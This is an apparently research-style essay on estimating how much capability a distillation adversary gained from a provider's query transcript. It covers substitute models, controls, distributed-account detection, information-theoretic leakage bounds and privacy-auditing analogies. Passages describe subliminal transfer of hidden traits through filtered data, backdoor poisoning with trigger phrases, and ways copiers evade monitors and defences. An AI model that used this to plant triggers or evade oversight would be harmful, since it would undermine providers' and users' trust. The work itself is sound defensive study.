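Yan and colleagues attribute the low readings in the last column to the decision tree. The spam filter was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and they argue that representing the attacker's knowledge as a tree lost information. If they are right, a substitute will underestimate the leak whenever the adversary's learning method suits the protected model better than the provider's does. But part of the difference may come from the units, since in the loan example 80%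 agreement corresponded to an information-gain status of only 28%.

Yan and colleagues wanted their monitor to estimate the theoretical maximum leak, reasoning that an adversary will eventually make full use of what it holds. But the monitor's readings in the table are lower than the agreement the attacker's copy had already reached, so a provider could not have treated them as an upper limit. The method also requires inputs that are rows of numbers. The largest of the four test datasets had 112 features, and the researchers report that the defence works less well with more. A language model provider would need some other way to compare a conversation with terabytes of training text.

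### Why the estimate is a floor

Any estimate of leakage makes assumptions about the attacker, and Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) set these out in a framework they call Model Privacy. They measure a defence by the error that remains in the best copy an attacker can make from n pairs:

PL = inf_(Q,T) sup_f E[ℓ(f, f̂)]

The protected model is f, the copy is f̂, and E[ℓ(f, f̂)] is the average difference between them. Q is the attacker's way of choosing queries, and T is its learning method. For each combination of Q and T, sup is the error on the model in a given class that is hardest to copy, and inf is the smallest of these errors across all combinations. Wang and colleagues also allow for side information, meaning anything the attacker knows beyond the query-answer pairs, such as the protected model's architecture or data from other sources.

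A provider with a transcript has the attacker's queries and the answers, but not the attacker's learning method or side information, which can determine how much has leaked. Suppose the protected model computes y = 3x and the transcript contains its answers for x = 0 and x = 1, which are 0 and 3. An attacker who knows that the model is a straight line can recover it exactly from these two pairs. An attacker who always reuses the answer to the nearest old query gets only a crude approximation from the same pairs, and would answer 0 for x = 0.4, where the protected model gives 1.2.

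Each trained substitute tests only one training method T. Trying more methods can reveal a larger leak but can't make the leak smaller, so the provider should base its estimate on the best substitute it manages to train. It should compute the final score on fresh test questions, because the substitute that did best on the first test may have been partly lucky. Someone else may still train a better copy, so the result is a lower bound on what the transcript can teach. A particular adversary with a weaker starting model may learn much less.

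A provider can raise this floor by making better use of the same answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a copier by its query budget (the number of calls it can make), its data budget (the number of different prompts it has) and its interface profile (what the provider's API lets it send and see). A transcript of 20,000 calls on 5,000 prompts contains four answers per prompt on average. If the provider trained on only one of the four, it would ignore that the copier could compare them and keep the best. The paper sets no limit on the copier's own processing, since the provider can't control it.

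Libon and colleagues tested a defence called antidistillation sampling, which changes a model's choice of words so that its answers teach a student less. The earlier evaluation of this defence had trained the student on the raw answers. At the stronger of the settings that kept the teacher useful, the student ended up worse at school mathematics than before training. Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages from the answers, which required no extra queries, and the student then did better than before training at all of these settings. A provider that had used the raw answers to estimate leakage would have found a negative gap recovered and concluded that the answers were useless. Doubling the number of queries on the same prompts almost cancelled the defence at its three mildest settings, because the copier could ask again when an answer was wrong. Answers produced without such a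 defence probably need less repair, but the provider should still clean and filter them as a competent copier would.

### Comparing with a control

A substitute can also improve for reasons unrelated to the protected model, since training on any reasonable answers to the suspect's questions might help. To check for this, the provider needs a control, made by training the same starting model in the same way on the same questions, but with answers from another source.

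In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) extracted image classifiers and a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They varied how much of the protected model's training data the attacker already had, without labels. On the CIFAR-10 images, an attacker with 10% of the data got a copy with 79.21% accuracy, and one with 50% got 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the protected model. Sending other images as well improved the copies by up to 50% for attackers with only 1% of the data, but by at most 1.4% for those with half of it. Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to the right kind of data matters more than any clever choice of queries.

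The researchers then trained copies on the same images with the true labels instead of the protected model's answers. These copies were almost as accurate as the extracted ones at every amount of data, and they learned about as fast. The protected model had only saved the attacker the work of labelling, which the researchers priced at about $2,000 for the full set of 60,000 images. A provider that trained a substitute on this attacker's transcript would have measured a severe leak, although the attacker could have gained the same capability by paying a labelling service.

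Suppose a control in the earlier example scores 52, between the starting model's 40 and the substitute's 58. The control recovers 12/40 = 30% of the gap and the substitute recovers 45%, so only 15 percentage points of the substitute's recovery depend on the protected model's answers. A provider that fears a copy could help with cyberattacks should use the full score of 58, because the capability is dangerous wherever it came from. If the provider wants to know what its own answers contributed, for example to claim damages, it should use the 6-point difference between the control and the substitute.

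The control is harder to build for language models. Almost anyone can label a picture of a dog, but correctly solving a difficult programming problem takes an expert or another strong model. Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medical data, where labels are expensive, and the skills that copiers sought in 2026 look closer to that case. The provider could use the best freely available model to answer the suspect's questions, then train the control on those answers. If the control did much worse than the substitute, the suspect had obtained something it could not easily have got elsewhere.

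### When the transcript is incomplete

The estimate will be too low if the provider has found only some of the adversary's accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated this by hiding 50 copying accounts among real users of a chat service. Each copying account sent about as many queries as an ordinary user, and the monitor could use only the text of the queries. When its best-calibrated test flagged a group of accounts, 94–100% of them belonged to the campaign, but the group included only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. A substitute trained on the answers those flagged accounts received would have missed most of the adversary's data. In the test by Kesarwani and colleagues, a provider that knew of only one of five colluding users would have estimated 28% instead of 69%.

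In Khilar's main tests, copying accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts observed. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable. Text works better combined with other evidence. If the provider already knew 30% of the campaign's accounts, for example from payment records, Khilar could extend the group to 96–100% of them, though only with settings that assumed the campaign's size. Innocent customers who ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts also set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as copiers did.

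The accounts that a provider misses may contribute less to a copy. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 queries from each type of campaign, and the types that escaped every detector improved its mathematics at most 42% as much as an easily detected one did. However, campaigns that relay real users' questions may be undetectable from text alone, and Anthropic has reported such relays. Anthropic also found that the account networks spread their traffic across its own API and third-party cloud platforms, so a provider may need logs from other companies to assemble a transcript.

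According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), purchased conversations took place on legitimate accounts, so even perfect detection of fake accounts would not uncover them. The provider can train one substitute on the accounts it is sure belong to the adversary and another that also includes the doubtful ones, to see how much the attribution matters, but neither would cover the purchased conversations.

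Once the adversary releases its model, the provider can examine the copy directly. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) relies on a model's tendency to have a lower loss on text it trained on than on other text. In *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026), such tests barely distinguished distilled models from independently trained ones when they used one example at a time, scoring 0.64 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining 500 examples separated the two groups perfectly. However, all the models had the same starting model, which the researchers knew, and a provider may have to guess it. A provider that does know the starting model can also put the released copy's score into the gap-recovered formula in place of the substitute's. This measures what the adversary achieved with all its data, including the pairs missing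 from the transcript.

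## What do answers from the substitute reveal that the adversary did not already have?

If the provider builds the substitute only from the transcript and public material, the substitute's answers reveal nothing new about the protected model, however many questions the suspect asks. This can be proved, but only under conditions that a provider could break without noticing. The proof also covers only information, and an adversary who lacks computing power or training skill can still gain a good deal from answers that contain no new information.

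### Why the answers carry no new information

Mutual information measures the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from learning another. Suppose the protected model would choose one of four options on a multiple-choice question, and the adversary considers all four equally likely. The adversary's uncertainty is 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions would identify the model's choice. A hint that rules out two options leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information, while a hint that leaves all four equally likely carries none.

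The same measure applies to a whole model. Let F be the protected model, T the transcript, P public knowledge and A the substitute's answers to new queries. The marginal leakage is what the new answers reveal about F beyond T and P:

I(F; A | T, P) = H(F | T, P) − H(F | T, P, A)

H(F | T, P) is the uncertainty about F that remains for someone who knows the transcript and everything public, and H(F | T, P, A) is what remains after they also read the new answers.

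Processing data cannot add information about its source, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. Someone who has only a blurred photograph of a page can sharpen or crop it, but cannot recover a word that the blur has wiped out. They may guess the word correctly, but nobody can tell from the retouched photograph whether the guess is right.

Training a substitute on a transcript is processing of this kind. The provider computes each answer from T, P, the adversary's query and some random choices R, such as the order of the training examples and the sampling of each word. The adversary chooses each query from T, P, the answers so far and random choices of its own, R′. Once T and P are fixed, R and R′ therefore determine the entire later conversation, and

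I(F; A | T, P) ≤ I(F; R, R′ | T, P) = 0

The inequality is the data-processing inequality. Its right-hand side is zero because the random choices are independent of the protected model. The argument holds for any number of queries, even if the adversary adapts each one to the previous answer.

In the earlier example of a model with four weights, the substitute answers 0 to the query (0, 0, 1, 0) whether the true third weight is 2 or 200. The adversary therefore learns nothing about the third weight, only how the substitute answers, which it could have worked out for itself.

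The randomness has to be fresh, or independent of the transcript and F together. Suppose F is a single secret bit, and the transcript shows only whether F equals a random bit R. Neither the transcript nor R alone reveals F, but together they determine it. A provider should therefore not reuse the random numbers that the protected model used to sample its earlier answers.

The proof also fails if the transcript includes pairs that the adversary never received. It still holds if the transcript is missing pairs that the adversary did receive. An adversary that has bought extra conversations already has everything in the substitute's training data, so it learns nothing new about F from the substitute's answers.

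The provider doesn't have to publish its training recipe. If the engineers chose the recipe without reference to the protected model, it counts as part of R, and the substitute's answers can at most reveal something about the engineers' methods. But a company that uses the same unpublished methods for both models breaks this condition, because those methods helped produce F.

### When the starting model comes from the protected model

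A provider usually has smaller or earlier versions of its protected model, and any of them would make a convenient starting model for the substitute. The substitute would then contain capabilities that never appeared in the transcript, as BODAME's surrogate did. The provider might try to avoid this by training the starting model only on the protected model's answers about harmless subjects, but research on subliminal learning suggests that this can fail.

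Cloud and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment and explained its design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers give a teacher model a standing instruction that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every completion that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat, although it has seen neither the instruction nor the word. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In their tests, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, the general model that developers train further for particular uses, but not from GPT-4.1 to a model of the Qwen family.

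Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether a model's answers on unrelated topics can also pass on skills, which a provider has more reason to protect than a fondness for owls. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which the base model did correctly 27.3% of the time. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, filtered to remove anything about counting or spelling. A student from the same base, trained on those answers, counted correctly 44.1% of the time. A control student, trained on the base model's own answers to the same instructions, stayed at 26.6%, so the gain came from the teacher. When the researchers trained only the attention weights of both models, which relate words to one another, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%.

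The base model could already count letters to some extent, so Dubiński and colleagues tested a skill it could not have had, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this, after which its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's unrelated text explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. But this student had learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average.

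An adversary that receives only text would have trouble collecting a skill of the latter kind. But the provider has the probabilities, and developers commonly use them to distil a smaller model from a larger one. A starting model made this way may contain some of the protected model's skills even if every training text was about something else.

Subliminal learning also matters when the starting model has never seen the protected model's answers. If the provider starts from the unreleased base model it used to develop the protected model, training on the transcript may bring out skills that an adversary with an unrelated starting model could not get from the same text. The proof of zero leakage does not apply here, because the base model is not public and so is not part of P. If anyone can download the starting model, the adversary could bring out the same skills itself. This is true even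 if the model's developer once trained it on the protected model's answers, because whatever it learned from them is already public.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. In one of their tests, an untrained Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its replies. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the share rose to 20.8% with an addition of the size Cloud and colleagues used, and to 50.4% with a larger one. The share was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standing instruction used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

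*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. It also found the effect between unrelated models, which contradicts the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must start from the same initial weights. However, the strength of the effect differed greatly between the two cases. The table gives the share of training runs in which the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the typical size of the increase in those runs.

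| Teacher and student (Pythia, except the last row) | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues measured preferences in small models, so their figures provide little evidence about how much programming skill would pass between large ones. The figures do suggest that using an unrelated starting model prevents most of this transfer, whereas rearranging the text may not. In Pythia, numbers drawn at random, with only their frequencies matched to the teacher's, still produced 40–92% of the effect.

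### Tuning against the protected model

The provider can also add information about the protected model after training, by how it selects the substitute. Suppose it trains 16 versions from the transcript and a public starting model, compares each with the protected model on fresh questions, and uses the closest match. None of the versions contains anything new, but the choice among them depends on the protected model's answers to those questions.

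The leak is at most the information in the choice itself. If J is the number of the chosen version and k is the number of versions, then

I(F; A | T, P) ≤ H(J | T, P) ≤ log₂ k

Choosing among 16 versions of the substitute can reveal at most 4 bits. A single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so the choice probably reveals less than a short reply from the protected model would.

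The limit rises quickly if the provider consults the protected model more often. If the protected model marks each of 20,000 training examples as good or bad, the marks can carry up to 20,000 bits. If it rewrites the examples, the rewrites are new answers that the substitute may pass on. The provider can avoid the problem by choosing a version of the substitute based on its results on pairs held back from the transcript, or on public tests with published answers. It doesn't need this precaution when it only wants to estimate past leakage, because the suspect never sees a substitute trained for that purpose.

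### What the moment of the switch reveals

The adversary may notice when the substitute takes over. If the provider switched because of shared payment details, the adversary learns something about how the provider detects adversaries but nothing about F. If the decision to switch depended on the protected model's behaviour, its timing can reveal information about that model. Over 10,000 queries, a single switch at some point, or no switch at all, can reveal up to log₂ 10,001, or about 13.3 bits. If the provider decides separately for each query which model answers, those decisions can reveal up to 10,000 bits.

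Database researchers met the same problem when deciding which questions about confidential records were safe to answer. Suppose a user asks for the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cara, and the answer is 90,000. The user then asks for the highest salary between Ann and Ben. If that figure is below 90,000, answering would reveal that Cara earns exactly 90,000, so a system designed to protect individual salaries refuses. If it is 90,000, the system answers, since Cara's salary could be anything up to that amount. But a user who knows this rule can infer from a refusal that Cara earns 90,000.

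*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed that the system should decide whether to answer a new question without looking at the true answer. It may use only that question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user also has. In the salary example, one possible answer would expose Cara, so the system refuses whatever the true figure is. The user could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. However, the system also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless.

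Offline auditing checks past answers for a leak, so it detects breaches only after the fact, according to Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing*. A method that works offline may not work online, where the system must decide about each new question as it arrives, because refusals can reveal information. A provider could leak information in a similar way if it used its estimate of past leakage to decide when to switch a suspect to the substitute. Suppose it switches once the gap recovered reaches 30%. The formula for the gap recovered includes the protected model's score, so the adversary can learn something about that score from the timing of the switch.

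The substitute's score on a public test with published answers would be a safer trigger, because it depends only on the transcript and public material. An adversary that could calculate the score exactly might stop just short of the threshold, but the provider can keep the threshold secret or choose it at random. Simulatable auditing would require that the adversary be able to predict the switch, which is stricter than the provider needs. It is enough that the trigger reveals nothing about F beyond what the transcript and public knowledge already reveal.

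### Sending hard queries to the protected model

A provider might use the substitute only for easy queries and keep sending hard ones to the protected model, so that the suspect notices no drop in quality. How much this leaks depends on how the provider recognises a hard query. If its software compares the two models' answers and returns the protected model's whenever they differ, the substitute protects nothing, because the suspect always receives the protected model's answer.

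The software could instead forward a query when the substitute's confidence is low. That confidence depends only on the transcript, public material and randomness, so the decision to forward reveals nothing new, and only the forwarded answers leak. If the software forwards 500 of 10,000 queries, the adversary gains 500 new pairs. The provider can then add those pairs to the transcript and retrain the substitute without further leakage. But the forwarded queries may be the ones from which the adversary learns most.

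Hardt and Rothblum (2010), in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, developed a similar arrangement for databases. Their system keeps a hypothesis, an estimate of what the database contains, which starts by treating every kind of record as equally common. For each question, such as what fraction of people smoke, the system

1. calculates the true answer and adds random noise to it;
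2. compares the result with the hypothesis's answer;
3. if the two are close, returns the hypothesis's answer and leaves the hypothesis unchanged;
4. if they are far apart, returns the noisy true answer and corrects the hypothesis.

Suppose the database records whether each person smokes and whether they are over 50. The hypothesis starts with 25% of people in each of the four groups, so its estimate for the share of smokers is 50%. If the noisy true figure is 20% and the permitted difference is 10 points, the system returns 20%. It then reduces the weight of both groups of smokers, say by half, and rescales all the weights to add up to 100%, which leaves the hypothesis with 33% smokers. If the next question is what share of people are over 50, the hypothesis's estimate is still 50%. A noisy true figure of 47% is within 10 points of that, so the user receives 50%.

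The user could have calculated that 50%, since the starting hypothesis is public and every correction follows from an answer the user has seen. The user learns only that the true figure was close enough to need no correction. That is still information about the database, so the noise has to protect the outcome of the comparison as well as the answers. Hardt and Rothblum show that for most questions, changing any one person's record would not change that outcome. Only borderline cases reduce privacy, and these are few because each has at least a one-in-six chance of leading to a correction.

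The number of corrections is limited because each one brings the hypothesis closer to the database. The distance between them, measured by relative entropy, starts at no more than log N, where N is the number of possible kinds of record. With n people in the database, each correction reduces the distance by at least √(log N)/n, so there can be at most n√(log N) corrections, however many questions the user asks.

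Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) applies a related idea to training a model. The developers divide sensitive data among many teacher models, which vote on labels for public examples, and a student model learns from the noisy results. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an interactive version in which the system first gets the student's own prediction. For each class, it subtracts the number of votes implied by the student's probability from the number the teachers cast. If the largest difference, plus noise, reaches a threshold, the student receives the teachers' label. Otherwise, the student trains on its own prediction if its confidence is high and skips the example if not.

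One experiment used 5,000 teachers and a threshold of 3,500 for the difference between the teachers' votes and the votes implied by the student's prediction. Suppose 4,800 teachers vote for the letter A, with no noise added. If the student gives A a probability of 90%, which implies 4,500 votes, the difference is only 300 and the teachers' label stays hidden. If the student gives A a probability of 10%, which implies 500 votes, the difference is 4,300 and the student receives the label.

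The experiment involved recognising 150 printed symbols. Privacy loss is measured by ε, where a smaller number means that any one training example has less influence on what the student sees. The interactive version, which consulted the student's predictions, produced a student with 73.2% accuracy at an ε of about 0.84. A version that considered only whether the teachers agreed reached 73.5% at an ε of 1.02. Consulting the student's predictions therefore reduced ε by about a fifth with nearly the same accuracy. The number of labels it saved is harder to determine, because Papernot and colleagues report 4,341 answered queries in their table of results and just over 10,422 in the text.

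Both systems support the basic design of a substitute. Answers that the user could have worked out leak nothing by themselves, and the leakage comes from checking them against the protected source and from correcting them. PATE counts every check as leakage, even when the teachers' label stays hidden. A provider that compares its substitute with the protected model before each reply should count those comparisons too.

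The privacy guarantees do not carry over, because they protect single records and deliberately let the user learn the overall pattern. Hardt and Rothblum's system is designed to answer every question accurately, and PATE is meant to produce a capable student. Here the overall pattern is the model's capability, which the provider wants to protect. If a guarantee limits the effect of changing one record to a factor of e^ε, the limit for m records is roughly e^(mε). At ε = 0.84, ten records allow a factor of more than 4,000, and swapping one protected model for another changes far more than ten records. The provider also cannot add numerical noise to an essay or a program as it could to a percentage.

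### Information and capability

Mutual information measures leakage as if the adversary had unlimited computing power. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so telling the primes to someone who already has the product adds no information. It could still save them a calculation that no existing computer can finish. Similarly, a transcript may contain everything the adversary needs to build a good copy, but the adversary may lack the means to build it.

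*Interactive Privacy via the Median Mechanism* (Roth and Roughgarden, 2009) describes another database system with the same gap. The system considers all small databases that fit its earlier answers, and answers an easy question with the middle value of the answers they give. A user who knows that a question is easy could compute this answer alone, so the reply conveys only one new bit, that the question was easy. But the basic version has to consider so many databases that it is too slow to be practical, so receiving the answers would save the user an enormous amount of computation.

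The adversary's practical gain can be written as

G(C) = V_C(T, P, A) − V_C(T, P)

where V_C is the best test score the adversary can reach with a budget C of computing power and skill, using the material in brackets. If the budget covers training a substitute as good as the provider's and running it on the new queries, the adversary can produce equally useful answers itself, and G is zero. With a smaller budget, G can be positive even though I(F; A | T, P) is zero.

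The large Chinese laboratories that Anthropic named train their own models, so they probably have little to gain from a substitute trained on answers they already hold. A small group with a few thousand prompt-answer pairs and no training cluster could gain much more, because the provider would train a model on the group's data and run it for them. If the provider also cleans the transcript, as Libon and colleagues cleaned their answers, the group benefits, through the substitute's replies, from a step it might not have thought to take.

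The number of bits leaked is also a poor guide to their value to a copier. The 4 bits in a choice among 16 versions could identify the one that programs best, while thousands of bits about which adjectives the protected model uses most might be worthless.

The provider can limit what the suspect gains in practice by training two substitutes. The provider uses one to estimate past leakage, and that one needs to be as good as the provider can make it. The other answers the suspect and can be weaker, trained with less computing power on pairs the provider has not cleaned, so that the suspect receives less of the provider's work.

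## How does the share of already seen pairs affect the leak?

A provider does not have to train its substitute on the transcript alone. It can mix in other answers from the protected model, which the suspect has never received. The share of seen pairs in the training data is

p = seen pairs / all training pairs

With 9,000 pairs from the transcript and 1,000 new ones, p is 90%.

A provider might lower p because a transcript covers only what the suspect was collecting. A substitute trained on 20,000 programming answers may answer tax questions badly. Adding the protected model's answers about tax would make the substitute more capable and the suspect less likely to notice the switch. But each added answer may contain information about the protected model that the suspect did not have, and the substitute may pass it on when the suspect asks about tax.

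### A ceiling on the leak

The earlier proof of zero leakage needs only one more term, D_new, to cover mixed data. It stands for the unseen pairs, on which the substitute's answers A now also depend. With the other symbols as before,

I(F; A | T, P) ≤ I(F; D_new, R, R′ | T, P) = I(F; D_new | T, P)

The random choices R and R′ do not affect the ceiling because they are again independent of everything else. At p = 1 there are no unseen pairs, so the ceiling is zero if the starting model and the other conditions are sound. When p is below 1, the adversary can learn no more than it would if the provider handed over the unseen pairs.

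A crude figure for this ceiling comes from counting tokens. One token from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, which is about 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. If the provider adds 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and chose the queries without consulting the protected model, the ceiling is

1,000 × 500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8.3 million bits

That is about a megabyte. The true amount is far smaller, because anyone who has read the start of a sentence can guess much of the rest.

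The provider can get a tighter ceiling by first training a substitute at p = 1. It then adds up log₂(m/s) over every token in the unseen answers, where m is the probability that the protected model gave the token and s is the probability that this substitute gives it. A token counts as 1 bit if the protected model gave it 50% and the substitute gives it 25%, and as 0 bits if the two probabilities are equal. On average, the information in the unseen pairs cannot exceed this total, because the substitute's predictions use only material that the adversary also has. If the average were 0.3 bits per token, the ceiling for the 1,000 answers would fall to 150,000 bits.

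The total length of the substitute's replies also limits the leak. An adversary that receives ten replies of 500 tokens can learn at most about 83,000 bits, however much the provider mixed in.

All these figures limit information, which remains a poor guide to capability.

### Why p does not determine the leak

The model with four weights, w = (3, −1, 2, 4), shows that p alone is a poor measure of the leak. The suspect has the answers to (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and a substitute trained on those two has a mean squared error of 20. If the provider adds the protected model's answer to (0, 0, 1, 0), which is 2, the substitute learns the third weight and its error falls to 16. The suspect can then read off that weight with a single query.

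| Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | p | Substitute's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 100% | 20 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 67% | 16 |
| 200, each query sent 100 times | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 99.5% | 16 |
| 200, each query sent 100 times | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | 99.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 10 that use only the first two inputs | 17% | 20 |

The same weight leaks in the second and third rows, although p is 67% in one and 99.5% in the other. In the fourth row, p is 99% and the substitute leaks the whole model. In the last row, five-sixths of the training data is unseen, but nothing leaks because the suspect could have worked out all ten answers.

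The leak therefore depends on novelty, meaning how much an unseen pair tells someone who already has the transcript, public knowledge and the unseen pairs before it. For unseen pairs d₁, d₂ and so on, the ceiling is the sum of these amounts:

I(F; D_new | T, P) = Σᵢ I(F; dᵢ | T, P, d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

A second copy of the same pair adds nothing to the sum. The same is true of an answer the provider took from a freely downloadable model, since the suspect could have generated it too. Such answers lower p without adding to the leak, and a provider that only wants its substitute to handle tax questions might use them first.

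The suspect learns nothing from exact repeats only because this model always gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues point out that d pairs are enough to recover a linear model with d weights exactly, but if the provider adds independent random noise to each answer, the number of pairs needed to bring the expected error down to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. A language model that samples its words behaves a little like the noisy case, so the suspect can still learn something from a new answer to an old query, though usually less than from an answer to a new kind of query.

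The leak can also rise suddenly as coverage grows. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It learned 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums, and in some runs they stopped its training before it had discovered the general rule. They then trained students on a fraction of the 3,830 sums, using the first network's probabilities for all the possible answers. When that fraction was large enough, the students got all the remaining memorised sums right without having seen them. On sums the first network had not learned, the students did no better than it did. In other experiments, which used random data with no rule to discover, the students' accuracy on unseen items jumped once they had enough answers to determine the first network.

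A provider that mixes in unseen pairs a few at a time could reach the same kind of threshold, where one more batch reveals much more than the last. But the effect depended strongly on how much information the probabilities gave about the less likely answers. A suspect that receives only text would need far more pairs to reach that threshold, if it could at all.

### Share or number

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a rare experiment that varies this share. The researchers took 10,000 number sequences from a Qwen model instructed to love a particular animal, replaced some of them with unrelated numbers, and trained a student on the mixture. The more of the original sequences the mixture contained, the more often the student named that animal as its favourite. This was true whether the replacements were random numbers or came from the same model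 without the instruction. But since the total stayed at 10,000, the number of original sequences rose with their share, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data. They trained language models on data containing hidden documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, the attack worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. When the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to obey harmful requests after a trigger,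 the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share.

If unseen pairs behave in the same way, a provider cannot make 1,000 of them safe by adding more of the transcript. But the analogy is limited because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from the clean data. A transcript full of programming answers may well interfere with an unseen programming answer. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the attack.

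### Repetition and sampling weight

The share p is the fraction of seen pairs in a file, but training may use some pairs more often than others. A provider can show the model each unseen pair ten times as often as each seen pair, or the reverse. The share of seen pairs among the examples the model trains on can therefore differ a good deal from p.

In the four-weight model, giving the unseen pair a small share of the data delays the learning but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each training step moves the third weight towards 2 by one tenth of the remaining distance, multiplied by the unseen pair's share. With a share of one third, the weight reaches 2 well before step 1,000. With a share of 1 in 201, it reaches only about 0.78 by step 1,000, and the substitute's error falls to about 17.5 instead of 16. The weight then reaches 1.99 by step 10,000.

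Even at step 1,000, a suspect who knew the training recipe could calculate the true weight of 2 from the answer 0.78. So a low weight reduces what the substitute can do but may not reduce the information it leaks. Recovering the original answer would be much harder in a language model, where thousands of examples affect the same weights.

The number of times a model trains on each example can matter more than the number of examples. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions written by stronger models in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fixed training at 51,200 steps and used either many examples once each or fewer examples several times. These are the percentages of correct answers for one model, Olmo3-7B, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two years of a mathematics competition (AIME).

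| Different examples | Passes through them | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 11.5 | 17.7 | 22.3 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 20.2 | 33.3 | 29.2 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.2 |

Training for 128 passes through only 400 examples still beat training for one pass through 51,200 by 12 to 26 points. This is partly because the models finished only 24% of their solutions before running out of space after a single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished solution gives no answer. The comparison also holds the amount of training fixed, so it doesn't show that the other 50,800 examples were useless.

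A few hundred unseen pairs could therefore have a large effect if training repeats them often enough. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, scores kept rising while held-out loss got worse, and levelled off only when the model could predict nearly every token of its training data. A provider that follows the advice to keep the version of a substitute with the lowest held-out loss might therefore underestimate past leakage.

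Kopiczko and colleagues also trained one set of models on solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 passes, the models trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA, while those trained on correct solutions scored 23.4%. On the two mathematics tests, the sets differed by less than three points, and each did better on one test. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and were still useful practice. A weak substitute that often gets the final answer wrong could therefore still teach a copier how to reason at length.

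### How capability grows with the number of answers

Early results made extraction look unpromising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most of the answers came from a broad mix of conversations people had posted online. They also asked ChatGPT for 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. On that test ChatGPT scored 31, and the LLaMA models scored as follows.

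| Training data | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT answers | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted pairs | 22 | 27 |

Training on the 6,000 targeted pairs closed 7 of the 11 points (64%) between the larger model and ChatGPT. The broad mixture was more than ten times as large and made both models worse. A small number of unseen pairs focused on one skill in a substitute's training data could therefore leak more of that skill than a large number spread over many skills.

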